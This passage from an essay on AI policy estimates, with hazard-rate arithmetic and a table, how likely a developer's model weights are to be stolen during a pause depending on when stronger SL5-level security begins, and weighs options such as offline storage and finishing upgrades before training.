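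So most of the five-year risk comes before the upgrade. If the developer's security became perfect in month 18, the total would fall only from 36% to 30%. Halving the hazard during the first 18 months would lower it to 23%. The date of the upgrade also makes a large difference:

| Stronger protection begins | Theft before then | Theft within 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| First day | None | 11% |
| Month 6 | 11% | 20% |
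| Month 18 | 30% | 36% |
| Month 36 | 51% | 54% |
| Never | | 70% |

At 2% a month, the developer would reach a 10% limit in a little over five months. Even with the stronger protection from the first day, it would slightly exceed that limit over five years.

Eighteen months may also be too short. If SL5 becomes available at the beginning of 2028, a pause that starts in December 2026 would have about 13 months of weaker protection. But if SL5 becomes available at the end of 2029 and takes six months to switch on, that period would last about 43 months, and the five-year risk in the example would rise to 59%. People such as Lifland, who want to pause as soon as possible and think many years of slowdown are necessary, therefore have particular reason to worry about security in the first few years.

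Attackers may hurry if they know when the upgrade will happen. If a public deadline raised the early hazard from 2% to 3% a month, the five-year risk would be 46% instead of 36%. The upgrade also might not stop attackers who already had access. Moving the weights to a new building might shut out a network intruder, but a compromised employee could still have access after the move.

The developer can reduce the early risk by keeping the model in offline storage until the stronger protection is ready. If that kept the hazard at 0.2% a month from the beginning, the five-year risk would be 11%, as in the first row of the table. However, nobody would be able to study the model for 18 months. This could defeat the purpose of a pause meant to make that model safer, though researchers could work on older models while they waited.

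Finishing the upgrade before the model exists is safer still, and Anthropic's training delay is partly meant to allow this. Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary access and fix known flaws, but far too short to construct a shielded building or obtain a new kind of chip. A developer that insisted on SL5 before training would therefore have to wait until 2028 or later.
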